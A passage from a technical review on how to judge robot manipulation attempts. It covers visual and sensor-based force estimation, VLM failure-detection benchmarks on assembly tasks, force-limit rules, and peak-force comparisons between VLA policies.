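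*EgoPressure* (2024) moved this task to video filmed from the person's own viewpoint. Adding the hand's pose was expected to improve the estimates, but even exact joint positions changed the scores only slightly. The method still required a bare hand on a flat surface fitted with sensors.

More recent work extends the idea to handheld and moving objects. *HOPE* estimates pressure on various objects and tracks it over time. *EgoPHI* (2026) estimates contact and force for both hands on rigid objects and on objects with moving parts, such as hinged ones. According to Tristram and colleagues, it also takes the object's geometry as input and was trained on simulated forces. Its grip force estimates therefore depend on the forces that the simulation assigned. *EgoPhys* (2026) estimates the peak force and mechanical work of a contact, again from the person's own viewpoint. Peak force is more useful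 than work for judging whether something might have broken.

These methods could help check human demonstrations before a robot learns from them. They are unlikely to work on the robot, because metal and hard plastic fingers don't change colour or visibly deform under ordinary loads.

### Estimators that use a soft gripper

A flexible gripper can make grip force visible even when the object is stiff, because its fingers bend under load.

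*Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) compared a visual estimate of force with a common alternative based on the gripper's motor current. The visual estimate was off by 0.91 newtons on average and the current-based estimate by 4.20. The current-based estimate was often substantial when the measured force was close to zero. In one example recording, the visual estimate stayed near zero when there was little force and rose and fell with the grip force. In successful trials that used force to choose between candidates, the robot lifted an empty soda can and picked berries without crushing them.

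*A Model-based Visual Contact Localization and Force Sensing System* calculates force from a mechanical model of the gripper, because networks that predict force directly from images can fail in new situations. How the fingers bend depends partly on where the object touches them, so the system reconstructs the object in 3D with a depth camera on the wrist and keeps updating the point of contact. Its typical error was 0.23 newtons while the grip tightened and 0.48 newtons over the whole grasp, including with new objects.

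An average error of 0.91 newtons is small compared with the difference between a 4-newton and a 30-newton grip on a cup, but it matters more for finer distinctions. The median grips of Sarusi's two policies were only 1.35 newtons apart, so an estimator with this error could easily confuse two individual attempts. Averaging over many attempts would separate the policies better, as long as the estimator was not biased differently for each.

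An engineer who wants to judge grip force from video can therefore choose a flexible gripper and keep its fingers in view. This doesn't help with existing recordings of stiff grippers, which make up part of the data that judges learn from. Accuracy also depends on knowing the gripper, much as it depends on knowing the object in Pham's method.

### Errors on unfamiliar objects

Engelbracht and colleagues tested how well a model called ForceSight predicts force in new places. ForceSight takes an image with depth and an instruction such as "open the drawer" and predicts the force the action will require. Its typical error was 0.40 newtons on the data its developers had collected, but 2.57 newtons on the furniture recordings, or 2.23 when the researchers counted only the force along the direction of movement.

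By the second measure, the error ranged from 1.09 newtons in a living room to 3.53 newtons in a kitchen with a fridge and an oven. The researchers suspect the training data included few stiff or heavy mechanisms.

ForceSight predicts how much force a drawer should need, but a judge needs to know how much the robot used. A judge with a sensor reading could compare it with the prediction to see whether the robot had pulled much too hard. Without a reading, the judge could not use the prediction to tell a gentle attempt from a rough one, because it would be the same for both.

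### What people can see in a lift

People can infer some forces from very little visual information. In *Visual perception of lifted weight*, Runeson and Frykholm (1981) showed observers videos of a person lifting and carrying a box, with only 21 bright patches visible on the person and the box. The observers could still see how heavy the box was. *Perception of box lifting in a point light display paradigm* reports that in a 1983 follow-up, observers judged the weight accurately even when the lifters tried to feign a different one. According to Bingham, one cue that Runeson and Frykholm proposed was the way lifters lean to keep their balance. Speed is another cue, but a lifter can try to make a box look heavier by lifting it slowly. In *Perception of kinematic characteristics in the motion of lifted weight*, 30 observers identified weights between 5 and 25 kilograms from the lift alone,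 and speed influenced such judgments most. The size of the box can also influence judgments of its weight, according to *The relative influences of movement kinematics and extrinsic object characteristics*.

*Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays* found that observers were sometimes almost as accurate at judging the weight of boxes they saw lifted as when they lifted the boxes themselves. But a lifter's whole body has to carry and balance the weight, and observers were not asked to judge how hard the hands squeezed the box. A person watching a robot probably has fewer cues even for weight, because an arm bolted to a table doesn't lean to keep its balance, and within its load limit its controller can move a full cup at the same speed as an empty one.

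## How well camera-based judges do when contact decides the outcome

A camera-based judge can be useful without estimating force in newtons, as long as it can tell successful attempts from failed ones. FailBench measures how often VLMs can do this. Its 2,197 recorded attempts, 1,176 of them failures, come from fourteen public sources, twelve with real robots and two in simulation. About three quarters of the failures happened on their own while a policy or a person controlled the robot. People staged most of the others or constructed them afterwards from existing recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the sources' outcome labels, but inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

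The study compared thirteen judges: six general-purpose VLMs, two trained for robot work in general, and five trained specifically to detect robot failures. The judges included Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o but not stronger recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the scores may understate what the best current models can do.

The scores are balanced accuracies:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of failures judged as failures + share of successes judged as successes).

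A perfect judge has a balanced accuracy of 1. A judge that flips a coin averages 0.5, and one that always gives the same answer also scores 0.5, although its plain accuracy can look good. RoboFAC-7B, one of the five failure detectors, recognised all 30 failures in one FailBench source but also called 28 of the 30 successes failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53. The full collection behind that source has 960 failures and 244 successes. The same behaviour on that collection would give a plain accuracy of 81%, close to the 80.6% that RoboFAC's developers reported. Answering "failure" every time would give 79.7%.

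### The scores on assembly

Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a mean of 0.77 over the thirteen sources that contain both outcomes, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-it followed with 0.75. Gemini's scores ranged from 0.90 on the RoboFAC recordings to 0.60 on two collections that also contain force data, *RH20T* and REASSEMBLE. Gemma reached 0.71 on *RH20T*, but every judge did poorly on REASSEMBLE, a collection of assembly attempts, where the average was 0.52 and no judge exceeded 0.60 in the main comparison.

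FailBench includes only 124 attempts from REASSEMBLE, so a score of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.04. Even if all thirteen judges were guessing, the best would tend to score somewhat above 0.5. These data can't show whether the best judge is slightly or moderately better than chance, but they show that it isn't reliable.

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges do well when the outcome is visible in how objects move, but that their accuracy is close to chance when it depends on contact. In the misjudged attempts they reviewed, the judges had mostly noticed when a robot handled the wrong object and mostly missed when a gripper closed on nothing or a grasp slipped. They did not label the whole benchmark this way, so the numerical evidence for their conclusion comes mainly from REASSEMBLE.

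### What REASSEMBLE contains

Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues (2025), in *REASSEMBLE*, recorded 4,551 actions, of which 4,035 succeeded. A person remotely controlled a robot arm to pick up, insert, remove and put down 17 objects, including pegs, gears and electrical connectors, on a standard board for testing robot assembly. The control device let the person feel part of the contact force, because someone who cannot feel it might push hard enough to damage a connector. Two external cameras and one on the robot's wrist filmed the work. The researchers also recorded sound, force and torque at the wrist, and the output of an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of full frames.

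Insertion failed most often. The person had to bring the part to its socket, search for the right alignment and press it in. Some parts also had to be turned to lock. Picking failed mostly because the gripper missed the object or let it slip, and removal often failed because the part jammed.

For the FailBench sample, Navasardyan and colleagues drew eight failures from each of eight kinds of movement, such as grasping, lifting, aligning, twisting and pushing. The score of 0.60 therefore covers both missed grasps and parts that were not fully seated, and separate scores for the two could differ.

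### Why a seated and an unseated part look alike

Suppose a plug stops one millimetre short of its final position. If a camera covers a scene one metre wide with 1,280 pixels, the gap spans about 1.3 pixels when seen from the side. It is barely visible to a camera that looks along the direction of insertion. The wrist camera is closer, but when a part is inserted from above, it looks roughly along that direction, and the plug and gripper can block its view of the socket.

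The last millimetres of an insertion may also depend on force. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) models this in a simulated task. Once the peg is 3 millimetres deep, it advances only under a sustained push of more than 15 newtons, and the attempt succeeds only if the peg gets within 1 millimetre of the bottom. A robot that pushed with 10 newtons would make the same approach but leave the peg slightly too high. In tests with real connectors, the researchers counted an insertion only if the plug reached its mechanical limit, not if it merely looked seated on camera.

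Video of an assembly attempt is sometimes informative, though. Sliwowski and colleagues checked by hand that their success labels matched the events in the videos, which suggests that people can see many outcomes on video. But the checkers knew the board and also had the other recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that camera-based judges may lack this knowledge of the board or may struggle with such small parts. Someone who has never seen a particular connector doesn't know how far it should stick out when seated.

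### Attempted remedies

Navasardyan and colleagues write that more reasoning does not help models judge, but their only evidence is that Gemma's written reasoning was longer for wrong verdicts (1,868 characters on average) than for right ones (1,464). Difficult attempts could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. The researchers report no test in which a model judged the same attempts again with more reasoning, so whether it would help is still unknown.

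The judges often erred on different attempts, so the researchers also let the best three vote. Voting raised the overall score by about two points but scored only 0.55 on assembly, lower than Gemini alone. Voting helps little when each judge's accuracy is close to chance. For example, three judges that are each right 55% of the time and err independently would be right about 57% of the time by majority vote.

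After specialised training, all five failure detectors had lower average scores than the general-purpose models they were built from, though for two the gap was at most 0.003. On assembly, only the detector Guardian beat its starting model, scoring 0.53 against 0.50.

Training on images of the board itself might work better. Sliwowski and colleagues trained a model on wrist-camera images from REASSEMBLE to recognise whether an image shows the state before or after an action, and it was right 96% of the time. But a plug looks very different before and after insertion, so the result does not show that such a model could tell a fully inserted plug from one that is almost in.

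Cropping the video helped most. One VLM, which did not know the outcome, used four frames and the instruction to draw a box around the region that should determine the verdict. A second VLM then judged the cropped video. Images from moving cameras, such as those on the wrist, were not cropped. With Gemini in both roles, the mean score rose from 0.773 to 0.797, or 2.3 points before rounding. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, 10.7 points, came on a simulated source, while scores on four of the thirteen sources fell or rose by less than two points.

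On assembly tasks, cropping corrected twelve of Gemini's verdicts but made nine correct ones wrong. Gemma did better with the boxes Gemini drew, and better still when the researchers kept the full frame and blacked out everything outside the box.

| Judge and input | Mean over sources | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, main comparison | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, main comparison | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Majority vote of three judges | 0.78 | 0.55 |
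| Gemini, rerun with full frames | 0.773 | 0.567 |
| Gemini, cropped | 0.797 | 0.591 |
| Gemma, rerun with full frames | 0.768 | 0.608 |
| Gemma, cropped to Gemini's box | 0.787 | 0.634 |
| Gemma, area outside Gemini's box blacked out | 0.784 | 0.652 |

The ceiling of 0.60 applies only to the main comparison. The researchers reran the models for the cropping tests with settings that reduce randomness, and Gemma scored 0.608 even without a crop. Its best assembly score was 0.652, a gain of about five correct verdicts out of 124. Part of that gain may be luck, because the researchers tried several variants on the same attempts.

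Cropping removes distractions from the image but adds no information about contact. If the judges had failed only because the decisive region was small and surrounded by clutter, cropping should have helped more. Enlarging the cropped region lowered Gemma's assembly score to 0.617, as expected if the recording never captured the missing detail.

### Assuming success under doubt

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning to see how the errors arose. Often the reasoning correctly identified what was uncertain, but the model still rated the attempt a success. In one case, the model passed an attempt without settling whether a toy was inside a drawer or only at its opening, although its reasoning had raised that question. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model described the apple as visible in the bowl. The model also counted a bolt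 as inserted after the robot had brought it to the hole and turned it halfway.

This informal reading followed no fixed protocol, covered a small share of the errors and relied mostly on Gemma's reasoning. The researchers say it supports no statistical claim. One source with 30 staged kitchen failures and no successes allows a rough check. Gemini recognised 40% of those failures in the main comparison and 57% in the rerun, while Gemma recognised 73% and 63%. But without successes from the same source, it is unclear whether the models favour success or find these attempts difficult. Two of the specialised detectors did not show this tendency and answered "failure" almost every time.

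Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a judge tends to pass failures or reject successes, which matters when its verdicts are used to filter training data. Suppose half of 100 recorded attempts succeeded. A judge that passes 90% of the successes and 70% of the failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.60. It keeps 45 successes and 35 failures, so 44% of the filtered data are failures. A stricter judge that passes 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures also scores 0.60, but it keeps 15 successes and 5 failures. Only 25% of its filtered data are failures, but it has discarded 35 of the 50 successes.

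*PROVE* (2026), a method for evaluating robots that move around while handling objects, diagnoses which conditions of a task a robot met and counts a condition as satisfied only if specific frames confirm it. A judge that used this rule for its overall verdict would be more like the stricter one in the example. It would report fewer false successes, but if a seated and an unseated plug looked the same, it would reject both.

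### Touching and being seated

The near-chance scores on assembly are compatible with the finding by Tristram and colleagues that features from frozen vision models reveal contact well above chance, because a jammed peg touches the board just as a seated one does. If every attempt in a test ended with the part touching its socket, a perfect contact detector would give the same answer each time and score 0.5. Telling a jammed peg from a seated one requires the insertion depth, or the way the force changed as the part went in, and the features captured these much less well than contact.

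The same applies to holding, since a gripper can touch an object on both sides and still lose it.

### Judging with and without force

The judges in FailBench received no force signal, so their scores cannot show whether they used the video badly or the video lacked the necessary evidence. The benchmark's labels also record only whether the robot completed the task. If a robot fully inserted a connector but pushed hard enough to crack its housing, the attempt would count as a success, so even a perfect score would not show that a judge could recognise excessive force or damage.

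Navasardyan and colleagues name adding force and sound as future work. The most informative experiment would have the same VLM judge the same REASSEMBLE attempts under several conditions:

- video and instruction only, as in FailBench;
- video, instruction and the force trace recorded during the attempt;
- video, instruction and a force trace from a different attempt at the same action, to check whether the model uses the content of the trace or merely reacts to having one;
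- the force trace and instruction without video.

If the correct trace raised the score and the wrong one did not, missing evidence would explain at least part of the failure. If neither helped, the trace might lack the answer or the VLM might be unable to interpret it. A small classifier trained directly on the traces could help decide between these two. If people who judged the same video without the other recordings scored far above 0.60, the VLMs would be making poor use of the evidence already on screen.

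Using all 516 failures in REASSEMBLE and as many successes would reduce the standard error from about 0.04 to 0.015. However, the person controlling the robot could feel the contact and might push again after noticing that a plug had not gone in. A judge could then learn to recognise this reaction instead of the state of the plug. The experiment would also provide little evidence about grip force, which a wrist sensor does not register.

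The force traces may help a judge. When Sliwowski and colleagues averaged the downward force across insertions of a waterproof connector, it dropped briefly about three quarters of the way through, as the plug lined up with its socket. The gripper then kept pushing until the connector snapped into place. A judge would have to find this pattern in a single attempt, where it may be less clear.

The benefit of force data probably depends on the part. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026) trained assembly policies with and without force input. Without it, success rates were 12 to 18 percentage points lower on a tightly fitting peg, 5 to 8 lower on a nut and at most 1 lower on a gear. An average over all 17 REASSEMBLE objects could therefore hide a large effect on a few of them.

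Experiments in which VLMs control robots also suggest that force readings would help, although choosing the next movement is a different task from judging a finished attempt. Shan and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra insert a peg in simulation. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts with force readings and in seven of ten without them. These similar counts don't show how the readings helped. Seven of the eight successes with readings came while Astra was using them to align the peg, whereas all seven without readings came from a final push that the instructions prescribed.

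In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), Astra had to sort blocks by hardness. In one run without touch, it mistook a hard block for a soft one and put it on the wrong plate, where the block lay still. A judge that saw only the video would have had little reason to object to the placement.

A VLM can still misread a force signal. In *TacZero* (Tanaka, 2026), Astra inserted real pegs successfully in 15 of 20 attempts when given tactile readings as numbers, and in 10 of 20 without them. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. In some failures with touch, Astra reported that the peg had reached the bottom when it had jammed higher up. Both situations produce resistance from below, so a judge would need to combine the force with the depth to tell them apart. Astra's notes often mentioned vertical forces but rarely the sideways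 forces that might have indicated jamming.

The format of the force information also matters. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Astra's success rate on five contact tasks was 14% with camera images alone. It rose to 30% when the researchers added tactile images and to 50% when they instead described the forces in text. An experiment that gives a judge force information only as a plotted curve could therefore underestimate how much that information helps.

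No published study appears to have run the comparison with a VLM as the judge. The closest is *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), which tested a detector for unusual events on the same videos with and without data from the robot's own sensors. The sensor data helped most with problems closely tied to joint torques, such as the robot reaching the limit of its movement. It also reduced false alarms when the image changed but the robot was working normally. However, the detector only detects departures from normal behaviour and does not judge whether a part is seated.

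## Detecting excessive force with force-torque sensors and joint torques

Engineers usually check whether a robot pushed too hard with a force-torque sensor between the arm and the gripper. Torques at the arm's own joints provide a cheaper estimate. Neither method measures the contact force directly, so it has to be calculated in several steps, and an error in any step can make an attempt look gentler or rougher than it was.

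### From bent metal to contact force

In a typical six-axis sensor, short metal beams connect an outer ring to a hub. A load on the gripper bends the beams slightly. Each beam carries strain gauges, which are thin strips of conductor whose electrical resistance changes as the beam's surface stretches or shortens. In a common foil gauge, the relative change in resistance is about twice the relative stretch, so a stretch of one part in 10,000 changes the resistance by about one part in 5,000. A circuit turns this change into a voltage.

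Every load affects several gauges at once. The manufacturer therefore applies known loads in many directions and calculates a calibration matrix C that converts the voltages into three forces and three torques:

wrench = C × (voltages − voltages at zero load).

With six voltages, C has 36 entries. Some of them correct for crosstalk, in which a downward push also slightly bends the beams that mainly respond to sideways force. If this correction is off by 2% of the load, a downward push of 100 newtons produces a false sideways force reading of 2 newtons.

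The result still includes the gripper itself, which hangs from the sensor. Its share has to come off:

contact force = measured force − gripper mass × (gravity − acceleration),

where the forces, gravity and acceleration are vectors. A 1-kilogram gripper weighs 9.8 newtons. Suppose an engineer sets the sensor to zero while the gripper points down, and the robot then turns it to the side. Without a correction, 9.8 newtons disappear along one axis and 9.8 appear along another, which adds up to a false contact force of 13.9 newtons. Accelerating the gripper at 3 metres per second squared adds an error of 3 newtons. Once the robot picks something up, the object's weight is part of the load too, so the program needs its mass or a new zero after the lift.

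The signal also contains electrical noise and vibration from the arm. A filter can smooth these out, but it can smooth out short impacts too. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) recorded wrist force 400 times per second and used a filter that smooths less when the signal changes quickly. The policy's input for current force was an average of 27 readings, about as many as arrive between two camera frames. That is reasonable for steering a robot, but a 12-newton impact lasting 5 milliseconds, like a cup landing on a hard table, fills only two of the 27 readings, and the average is 0.9 newtons.

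A judge should therefore measure the peak force before averaging the signal. In *Opt2VLA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to lift, push and wipe with a requested force. In hardware tests, they used a filtered signal only to find where contact began and ended, and calculated the force errors from the unfiltered signal.

Researchers can also lose peaks when they store the data. *FAVLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded wrist force 200 times per second but reduced it to 30 readings per second to match the cameras. If such a reduction keeps single readings and drops the rest, it has an 85% chance of missing a 5-millisecond impact, the same as video at 30 frames per second.

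### Estimating force from the arm's joints

A push on the gripper also loads the joints of the arm. The torque at a joint is the force multiplied by its perpendicular distance from the joint's axis, so 10 newtons at a distance of half a metre produce 5 newton-metres. Some arms have torque sensors in their joints. In others, a program infers the torque from the motor current, which is roughly proportional to it. Most of the torque usually has nothing to do with contact, so the program subtracts what it can explain:

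torque that resists the contact = measured torque − torque that carries the arm − torque that accelerates it − friction.

It then looks for the wrench at the gripper that would best account for the remaining torques in all the joints together.

Each subtraction can add error to the force estimate. Suppose the joint carries a 3-kilogram forearm whose centre of mass lies 0.25 metres from the axis. Holding it up takes 7.4 newton-metres, more than the 5 newton-metres from the contact. If the program's value for the forearm's mass is 5% off, the estimated contact force is off by about 0.7 newtons. If its friction estimate is off by 1 newton-metre, the force error is 2 newtons. In a posture where the push acts only 0.1 metres from the axis, the same friction error puts the force estimate off by 10 newtons, so the accuracy changes as the arm moves.

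Friction is the hardest term to model. It varies with temperature, speed and load, and it reverses direction when the joint does. In a stationary joint, it can take any value up to a maximum, so friction in the gears can resist part of a push without any change in motor current. A torque sensor on the output side of the gears avoids much of this problem. Grippers have the same problem, as the large errors of the current-based estimate in *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* showed.

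Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ForceDelta-VLA*, used joint-torque estimates on two robots without adding wrist sensors. They name precise force-torque sensors as future work for fine tasks. Besides costing less, joint torques register contact anywhere along the arm, such as an elbow against a shelf, whereas a wrist sensor registers only loads that pass through the wrist.

In a laboratory, force sensors can also be placed in the robot's surroundings. Liu's team measured wiping force with a force plate and the other forces with a separate sensor, and did not pass these readings to the robot. In the wiping trials, the commanded force ranged from 5 to 20 newtons, and the measured force differed from it by 7.0 newtons on average, although the two were almost perfectly correlated. A log of commanded forces could therefore have been used to rank these trials by force, but its values in newtons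 would have been wrong.

### The squeeze that a wrist sensor does not register

The squeezing forces of two opposed fingers cancel at the wrist. For the 0.3-kilogram cup, held still in the air, the readings after subtracting the gripper's weight are:

| Situation | Grip force | Sideways force at the wrist | Vertical force at the wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light hold | 4 N | 4 − 4 = 0 N | 2.9 N down |
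| Crushing hold | 30 N | 30 − 30 = 0 N | 2.9 N down |
| Light hold, table pushes up with 5 N | 4 N | 0 N | 2.1 N up |

Touching the table changes the wrist force reading by 5 newtons, but squeezing the cup with 26 newtons more doesn't change it, because the fingers push in opposite directions and their forces cancel. No limit on the wrist force could therefore separate the light hold from the crushing one. When the cup collapses, the fingers jerk inward in opposite directions, so most of that disturbance cancels too. The sensor may still pick up a short vibration and, if the cup was full, a loss of weight of about 1 newton for every 100 millilitres spilled.

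The arm's joint torques don't show the gripper's squeeze either. The gripper's motor does bear that force, so Sarusi could estimate fingertip force from motor current. A squeeze can also be measured when two arms apply it. Liu's humanoid lifts a box between its hands, and a sensor in either wrist of such a robot would register the force of that hand.

Forces can cancel outside the gripper too. A plug wedged in its socket may press on opposite walls at once, so the housing can be under more strain than the wrist reading would indicate. The sensor also doesn't measure contact area, so it gives the same reading for 20 newtons from a flat palm as for 20 newtons from the corner of a metal part. Wrist and joint measurements are therefore best suited to pushes, collisions and insertions, where the robot as a whole presses against something.

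### Peak, duration and impulse

A force recording becomes a verdict once someone states a rule. A peak limit fails an attempt if any reading exceeds a set value. An engineer can soften it by permitting a higher force for a short time. A third option is to limit the impulse, which is force multiplied by time, or the area under the force curve. The rules disagree on simple cases:

| Force on the object | Limit of 140 N | Below 280 N, and back under 140 N within 0.5 s | Impulse |
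|---|---|---|---|
| 200 N for 5 milliseconds | Fail | Pass | 1 N·s |
| 300 N for 5 milliseconds | Fail | Fail | 1.5 N·s |
| 200 N for 1 second | Fail | Fail | 200 N·s |
| 130 N for 10 seconds | Pass | Pass | 1,300 N·s |
| 5 N for 1 minute | Pass | Pass | 300 N·s |

An impulse limit of 100 newton-seconds would fail a minute of gentle wiping but pass a 300-newton blow. An impulse limit makes more sense for a single impact, but it still wouldn't distinguish a cup set down on a hard table from one set down on a soft mat, even though the peak forces differ.

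A peak limit suits brittle parts, because the highest load determines whether they break, but the sensor must sample fast enough to catch that peak. A limit that allows short excesses suits cases where only a sustained load does harm, such as soft material that slowly gives way or a motor that overheats.

### Pressing a simulated stove button

*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that applies such rules to robots in simulation. An engineer writes each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. While the policy runs, the tool calculates a robustness score, which is positive if the robot follows the rule and negative if it doesn't. The size of the score shows how far the robot is from the boundary between following the rule and breaking it.

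In one case study, Mensah and Kress-Gazit tested two VLAs on a task from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. The robot had to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50. Mensah and Kress-Gazit then required every contact force on the robot to stay below 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. Of the successful runs, 42 by OpenVLA-OFT and 47 by π0.5 broke this rule, each time while a finger pressed the stove button.

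Most of the violations were brief, but some were long presses, and a plain limit treats both alike. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that allows short excesses. The force must stay below 280 newtons, and at every moment it must have been under 140 newtons at some point in the preceding half second. The score is the smaller of two margins:

score = the smaller of (280 − current force) and (140 − lowest force in the last 0.5 s).

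Suppose the force jumps from 20 to 180 newtons and stays there. After 0.3 seconds, the last half second still contains a reading of 20 newtons, so the margins are 100 and 120 newtons and the score is 100. After 0.8 seconds, every reading in the window is 180 newtons, so the second margin drops to −40 newtons and the run fails.

| Successful runs, out of 50 attempts | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
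| Task completed | 49 | 50 |
| ... and never above 140 N | 7 | 3 |
| ... and within the rule that allows short excesses | 34 | 38 |

OpenVLA-OFT looks gentler than π0.5 under the plain limit but less gentle under the other rule. With 50 runs each, both differences could be due to chance, but a developer who used only one rule would have reported a ranking that depends on that choice. Long presses caused 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 15 remaining violations and 9 of π0.5's 12. The others were spikes above 280 newtons that each appeared in a single reading. The tool takes one reading per control step, 20 per second in this task, so it probably missed other short spikes.

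Mensah and Kress-Gazit took the 140-newton limit from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The limit concerns what a person can tolerate in a collision, so a run that exceeds it has pressed harder than a robot should press on a person. That matters if a hand could be in the way, but it does not establish whether anything on the stove would break. A sturdy stove button might take several hundred newtons, and a wine glass would break well below 140.

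The simulated forces themselves are also uncertain. Simulators commonly let two objects overlap slightly and push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap, so the result depends on how stiff the programmer made the contact. In the simplest model, without damping, the peak force of an impact is

peak force = speed × √(stiffness × mass).

For a 1-kilogram gripper that arrives at 0.1 metres per second, a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre gives a peak force of 10 newtons, and a stiffness of 1,000,000 gives 100. The force of a long press depends less on this setting and more on the robot's controller, which acts like a spring between the hand and its target position. If that spring has a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre and the target lies 5 centimetres behind the button's end stop, the finger presses with about 150 newtons on any hard surface. The long presses in the stove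 task are therefore better evidence of rough behaviour than the spikes. Measuring the actual forces would require running the policies on a real stove with a real sensor.

In simulation, *SPECOLA* checks each contact between the robot and another body separately, so the forces of two squeezing fingers would not cancel as they would at a wrist sensor. A rule tested this way may fail on a real robot that measures only the net force.

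### The 30-newton rule

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, chose a much lower limit for similar tasks. They tested three VLAs on eight simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg, opening a drawer and putting a mug in a microwave. They stopped an attempt and counted it as a failure after three consecutive readings above 30 newtons on a simulated wrist sensor. The VLAs succeeded in 9.86% of attempts on average under this rule, and in 17.29% with the researchers' adaptor, which uses a VLM to adjust how stiffly the arm holds its course and softens the arm further in response to force readings.

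Zhang and colleagues report that the unmodified VLAs often failed because of excessive force. They give no results for the same attempts without the force limit, so the share of failures caused by the limit is unknown. Stopping an attempt at the first violation also makes it impossible to tell whether the robot would have finished the task. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let runs continue after a violation, so they could report both violations and task completion.

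Requiring three consecutive readings over the limit is meant to keep sensor noise from failing an attempt. If noise alone pushes one reading in a hundred over the limit, independently of the others, a rule based on single readings would raise about 200 false alarms in a 20-second attempt with 1,000 readings per second. Three high readings in a row would occur by chance in about one attempt out of 50. However, filtering makes neighbouring readings similar, so three high readings in a row are then not much rarer than one.

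Counting readings also makes the rule depend on the sampling rate. A 5-millisecond impact produces about five readings at 1,000 per second, so the attempt fails, but at most one at 100 per second, so the attempt passes. A rule that states the duration in seconds can be used on different robots, as long as their sensors are fast enough to measure it.

### Choosing a limit

Zhang and colleagues justify their 30-newton limit only by referring to typical safe interaction forces. An engineer can narrow down the limit for a particular task by finding a lower and an upper bound.

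The force limit must be higher than the force the task needs. In Shan and colleagues' simulation, for example, inserting the peg took more than 15 newtons, so a limit of 10 would have marked every correct insertion as a failure. The limit must also be no higher than the force the weakest part can withstand, and finding that force usually requires testing the object. Measurement error narrows the range further. If a connector needs 15 newtons, its housing cracks at 25, and the joint-torque estimate can be off by 5 in either direction, only a limit of exactly 20 both accepts correct insertions and catches damaging ones. If the error were larger, no limit could reliably do both.

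If nobody knows the breaking force, an engineer could record the peak force in each of several careful human demonstrations and set an initial limit somewhat above the highest. Li and colleagues derived a 5-newton force threshold from the statistics of their demonstrations, though they used it to control how often a policy updates its movements, not to judge attempts. Setting a limit from demonstrations assumes that the demonstrators were gentle, which is doubtful if they could not feel the contact. To address this, Li's team turned the wrist readings into sound, which the operator heard through headphones. Each of the six force and torque components had its own pitch, and the volume rose with the load. Someone judging a recorded attempt could listen to the same signal.

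It also helps to count how many attempts pass at force limits of 10, 20, 30 and 50 newtons instead of at a single limit. If one policy passes more often than another at all four, the exact limit matters little for the comparison.

### Successful attempts on real robots differ in force

The stove runs were simulated, but successful attempts on real robots also differ in force. Dong and colleagues compared policies on nine tasks, including USB insertion, opening drawers and wiping a whiteboard. Their own policy combines a slow model that plans the movement with a small, fast one that corrects it using recent force readings. Their main comparison was ForceVLA, an earlier VLA with force input. The average peak forces below include only successful attempts.

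| Policy | One-armed robot | Two-armed robot | Success over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no force input | 18.9 N | 20.4 N | 47.2% |
| ForceVLA | 16.0 N | 16.8 N | 54.4% |
| ForceDelta-VLA | 11.8 N | 12.5 N | 82.2% |

ForceDelta-VLA's peaks were about 26% lower than ForceVLA's on both robots. On the one-armed robot, the difference is nearly six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

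The exact percentage is less certain because the averages pool different tasks, and each policy succeeded at a different mix of them. USB insertions make up 8 of ForceVLA's 57 successes on the one-armed robot and 16 of ForceDelta-VLA's 85. The percentage is also less certain because the forces are estimated from joint torques. Errors from a wrong value for the arm's mass affect all policies alike, but errors from acceleration depend on how a policy moves, and ForceDelta-VLA finished the tasks about five seconds faster.

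The gap was much wider with unfamiliar objects. ImplicitRDP, a policy with camera and force input, succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, with an average peak of 45.9 newtons. ForceDelta-VLA succeeded in 20 of 30, with an average peak of 13.6 newtons. Most of ImplicitRDP's five successes would probably have failed Zhang's 30-newton rule, but every policy here would have met the 140-newton limit.

Force measurements also show the effects of slow reactions. When Dong and colleagues delayed the planned movements by an additional 200 milliseconds in two insertion tasks, peak force in successful attempts rose by 3.7 newtons for ForceDelta-VLA and by 9.6 newtons for a version without the fast corrections. Success rates also fell, by 15 and 25 percentage points, but they don't measure the extra force in the attempts that still succeeded.

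Li and colleagues found similar differences with a real wrist sensor, which they used to measure peak force on two tasks with fragile parts. For mounting a gear, peak force averaged 7.6 newtons with their policy FAVLA, 10.9 with ForceVLA and 12.5 with π0, a VLA without force input. For tipping a cardboard box upright, the averages were 10.9, 12.6 and 12.8. The text describes these as averages over all trials, but a note in the appendix suggests that only successful trials were included. If failures were included, part of FAVLA's advantage could come from jamming less often.

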